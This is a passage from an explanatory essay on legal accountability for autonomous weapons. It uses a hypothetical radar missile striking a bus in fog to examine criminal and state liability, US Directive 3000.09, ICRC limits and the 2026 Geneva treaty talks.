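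That comparison needs figures that nobody has published. It also treats each mistake as separate, but an army with five hundred of these missiles could repeat the same engineering error with each one.

Heller also responds to the "many hands" problem, which is that so many people contribute to an autonomous attack that each can blame the others. He thinks a larger group may make accountability easier, because only one member needs to have had guilty knowledge. This argument works for his policemen, since the programmer knew almost everything that mattered. It works less well for the bus, because the engineers knew about the errors while the intelligence staff knew about the traffic, and criminal courts don't normally combine two people's knowledge to establish one person's guilt.

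Other writers argue that there is no gap because people control the weapon at many stages. *Accountability*, a chapter in Tim McFarland's book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, disputes the claim that autonomy would create a gap that makes the law ineffective. Ekelhof's account of NATO targeting, which describes the layers of human decisions before a launch, also supports this view. In the bus case, one question from the right person at nearly any layer could have saved the passengers.

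This is a good answer to the claim that nobody was in control, but controlling one layer does not make anyone a war criminal. An army could strengthen the answer by naming the officer who vouches for the traffic estimate and the one who vouches for the error rate. Investigators would know whose work to examine after a strike, and the army could discipline officers for negligence that falls short of a war crime.

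*Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) notes that states have agreed that machines cannot be held accountable for violations of the law of war. That agreement rules out holding the missile responsible but doesn't identify a person who is.

### Making the state pay without fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepts that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2016 she proposed making states liable for the resulting injuries, which she called "war torts". Tort law already works this way for some dangerous activities. For example, a company that uses explosives may have to pay for the damage even if it was careful.

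If the state had to pay for each wrong strike, the families would not have to prove the hardest parts of the case, which are what the colonel knew and whether a check on the road was feasible. The state would also have a financial reason to demand test results for buses before buying the missile.

There are good objections to Crootof's proposal. A rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war and change nothing. Judges who share Reinhardt's view would ask why a passenger killed by a missile's software should receive compensation when one killed by a stray shell does not. Crootof answers that these weapons are unusually unpredictable, which is more convincing for software that fails in unfamiliar surroundings than for a simple homing missile. Her proposal also provides no punishment, so punishing a reckless colonel would still require a criminal trial. Families would also have to prove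 whose missile killed their relatives.

### When the sensor log is the only record

If a radar-guided missile hits a bus in fog and kills the passengers, there may be no surviving witnesses. The missile's data may be the only record of why it selected the bus as a target.

Some lawyers expect digital records to make machines easier to investigate than soldiers. Heller finds it hard to imagine that a person could use an autonomous weapon to commit a deliberate war crime without leaving a trace in its system. Bo and colleagues say that digital trails and logs could help an investigation, but add that these advantages may not be unique to autonomous weapons. The Vincennes case supports their caveat, because the crewed ship's tapes exposed the crew's mistakes.

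But those tapes survived. The missile's seeker is in pieces and sent back no data. The launch settings could prove that the colonel chose a bus route, but not why the software selected the bus.

If the missile had been fitted with a link and had transmitted its last classification, the log would read "armoured personnel carrier, 96%", with no indication that this was wrong. An investigator with no other evidence might conclude that the missile had hit its target. The colonel's lawyer could use the same entry to support a defence of honest mistake.

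Raw echoes would be more useful than the label because experts could run them through other software, compare them with echoes from buses and armoured vehicles, and test whether the same seeker repeats the mistake. To establish who was on board, investigators would still need the wreck, the factory's list of workers and accounts from the people who were waiting for them at the next stop.

The army that fired the missile holds the log and has strong reasons to keep it secret. Some are legitimate, since an enemy who learned the target profile could disguise its vehicles, but others are not, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. A court could appoint experts to examine the data in private, but only if the state cooperated or the court could compel it to.

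A state's silence is less of an obstacle to a claim against the state than to a criminal trial. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, over mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the proof was. The families' government could argue for the same approach to a log that only the other army holds. A prosecutor could not use the missing log this way against the colonel, who is presumed innocent and may have no power to release it.

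## What states require, and what they are negotiating

No treaty required the army in the bus case to keep a sensor log, or to test its missile on buses before firing it along a bus route. National policies are more detailed than the law of war, and since 2014 states have been discussing in Geneva whether to add international rules.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American officials have defended the word as deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons.

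The directive's testing requirements matter more for a missile fired into fog. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic operational environments, against an enemy who takes countermeasures. It must also complete its attack within the time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that the commander intends. If it can't, it has to break off or get more input from an operator. An army that expects to fight in fog should therefore test in fog, on the kind of road where it plans to use the missile. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. If testers found that the software mistook one bus in five for an armoured vehicle, officials would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

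A radar-guided missile can be kept within a limit on area more easily than a limit on visibility. It can calculate when it has reached the end of its search area, but it may not detect fog at all, because fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres weakens its radar echo by only a few decibels. If a commander forbade launches when visibility was below one kilometre, people would have to apply that limit themselves.

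The directive's rule on lost communications covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle and loses communications, it must not choose new targets. The rule doesn't stop an autonomous weapon from continuing to select targets within its limits.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 classes a radar missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the chosen targets. An American crew firing at a column that reconnaissance had just located might meet this test. A missile sent to find any truck on ten kilometres of road would not, and it would need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need, and an enemy advance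 under cover of fog might prompt a request for a waiver.

Other governments described their approaches during the Geneva talks of September 2026. In an automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain's delegate wanted measures of control to cover both the weapon and "the manner and environment of its use". Israel's delegate said people could exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. On the Israeli view, people could meet the requirement for human judgement before a fire-and-forget missile left the aircraft.

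### Limits proposed by the Red Cross and SIPRI

In 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a joint study of practical limits on autonomous weapons. The limits apply to the weapon's settings, the place where a force uses it, or the people who supervise it. The ICRC recommended similar limits to governments in 2021.

| Limit | Risk it reduces | Can a fire-and-forget missile meet it? |
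|---|---|---|
| Types of target | People approve a class that includes civilian objects | Yes, through its target profile |
| Area | The missile meets more objects that it might mistake for a target | Yes |
| Duration | The traffic changes after launch | Yes |
| Scale | The same error recurs in many attacks | Yes, but a salvo needs its own limit |
| No civilians nearby | An error kills civilians | Only if people check first and nothing changes |
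| Human supervision | Nobody can correct an error after launch | No, unless it has a data link |

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why the ICRC wants the first limit, under which forces could use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An object that is military only because of its current use may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use.

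This restriction would not have saved the factory workers on the foggy road, because the colonel's order already named only armoured vehicles, which are military by nature. The restriction limits which classes of target people may approve, but it doesn't make the software better at recognising them. For a radar seeker, officials would also need to ask which civilian objects return a similar echo.

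The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without risking attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The objection is stronger for radar-guided weapons, because a radar seeker may not detect a white flag.

The experts in Geneva included several of these limits in their drafts. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that the paragraph on human control in the draft that states considered at the start of September restricted targets, time, area and the number of engagements, and allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets and mission. The chair's revisions that week removed the limit on the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored, and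 Norway explained that a weapon might need fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks. An army could apply the same idea to a stock of missiles by pausing after the first few launches until somebody had established what those missiles hit.

The drafts were more lenient about supervision. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, would let a state either ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time or build in a mechanism such as self-destruction. Brimstone destroys itself if it finds no target, so it could meet this requirement even if nobody could stop it from hitting a bus.

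### The text of September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its expert group finished three years of work by adopting a set of elements for a possible instrument. The group left open whether the instrument would be binding.

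Before the adoption, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon, according to an automatic UN transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It applies if planners have named only a class of targets and the weapon decides which objects to attack. A particular formation that planners have picked out is a "specific group of targets", which the text treats separately.

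On this reading, the definition would probably not cover the Brimstone salvo at Sebha, because NATO had already located the armoured vehicles. The chair did not say whether a civilian lorry among them would change that.

Earlier in that final week of talks, the group had argued over the order of three words. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel objected that this could suggest continuous human control over the weapon, and the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Pakistan feared that readers would think "control" included a machine controlling itself if "human" did not come before it. Türkiye accepted the new order shortly before the adoption, on the understanding that it created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

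Delegates also disagreed about whether a decision before launch is enough, a question that matters more when nobody can recall the missile. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan objected that a state could satisfy this requirement by making the determination in good faith, even if it had little or no ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed out that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change, and it wanted people to remain able to act on that reassessment.

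Singapore said that similar Irish wording would be impossible to follow in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Norway denied that the wording required constant control. In its view, whenever the law requires a new judgement, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon.

Singapore's example suits a gun defending a ship, but not a missile fired at a road after hours of planning. Suppose a drone's camera shows the armoured vehicles leaving the road a minute after launch, just as a bus turns onto it. Norway's wording would have required the army to have a way to redirect or stop the missile, while the colonel's judgement before launch might have been enough under the chair's wording.

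### What states removed in the last days

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) accuses states including Russia and the United States of weakening the text. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Austria, which attended the talks, complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, which supports the claim that the cuts came late. Neither Austria nor Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, is neutral.

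A day before the adoption, the chair's draft still seemed to contain the disputed terms. According to the UN transcript for 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations thought certain terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war, and he tried to keep them by adding a clarification. The complaint has some merit, because a missile that mistakes one bus in five for an armoured vehicle is still predictable in a statistical sense.

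Even so, the deletions matter for accountability. A reliability requirement would have given the weapons reviewer another reason to demand separate results for buses. A traceability requirement, if it meant the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack an object, would have been the closest the text came to requiring a sensor log.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the text now refers only to international humanitarian law (the law of war). When the chair presented the report, he described the text slightly differently, as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States had proposed similar wording, which Norway thought would still cover human rights law wherever it applies in war.

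### No rule for fog

None of these documents has a specific rule for fog or degraded sensing. Neither the December 2025 draft nor the chair's summary of the adopted text mentions sensors, weather or visibility. The provisions on testing come closest. The December draft included "realistic simulations", and the July 2026 draft, according to the ICRC, called for tests in "realistic and variable" environments. "Variable" is the more useful word here, because a test on a clear day can be realistic. The UN's *6th Meeting* (2026) records that Mexico asked for tests that reflected the unpredictability of real combat.

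The adopted text requires that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which should include fog. The December draft recommended that states use testing and training to ensure that the chain of command and the operators actually understood these effects. The chair changed this to ensuring that the effects "can be understood", since nobody can guarantee another person's understanding. The change would help the state in the bus case, because its engineers had results that anyone could have understood, even though nobody passed them to the colonel.

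A rule about degraded sensors might miss the main problem, which is that cameras can't be used to check the radar in fog. A more useful rule would require the person approving the attack to have some recent evidence besides the radar's output, whatever the weather.

The drafts also left investigations largely to the force that fired. The December version called for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that might have broken the law of war. Türkiye said nobody should read the final report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Families who wanted to know why the software selected a bus as a target would need some of that information, or an independent expert with access to it.

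### Why states disagree

Supporters of a treaty think general rules leave too much to each army. Austria warned that a "myriad" of national interpretations could undermine the law. Panama argued that human control was necessary to establish who was legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon broke the law. Shortly before the November conference, three campaign groups urged states to act before armed forces came to rely on these weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The history of air defence supports them on this point, since operators lost control through small steps that hardly anyone opposed.

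Russia maintains that existing law applies in full and sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war, and it wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. The bus case partly supports this view, because the colonel had probably broken an existing duty by failing to ask about traffic. A treaty could still have helped by specifying what evidence the weapons reviewer should demand. But neither the December draft nor the ICRC's proposed additions set a maximum error rate, so under a treaty based on them, commanders and courts would still have to decide how many mistakes were too many.

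Armed forces have a practical reason to resist strict limits. The RAF wanted Brimstone to work in all weathers, and Ukrainian officers describe Russian infantry slipping through in fog. If one side stops using radar weapons whenever cameras fail, the other can attack on those days. This is a good argument for owning such a missile, but a weaker one for sending it to search a long road. Firing only at vehicles that a radar drone has just located would keep much of the military benefit and give the missile fewer chances to find something else.

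### Two more years of talks

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, but states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reported, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, so a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that states gave no immediate mandate to negotiate one.

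Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for the expert group to begin them (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved another resolution, which the ICRC says 163 states used to call for negotiations on an instrument. The convention has only 128 members, so at least 35 of those states are outside it. Voting to negotiate an instrument also doesn't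 commit a state to accept a binding one.

Those states could start negotiations outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto, though Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines this way, after talks under the convention had produced weaker rules. Most states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.
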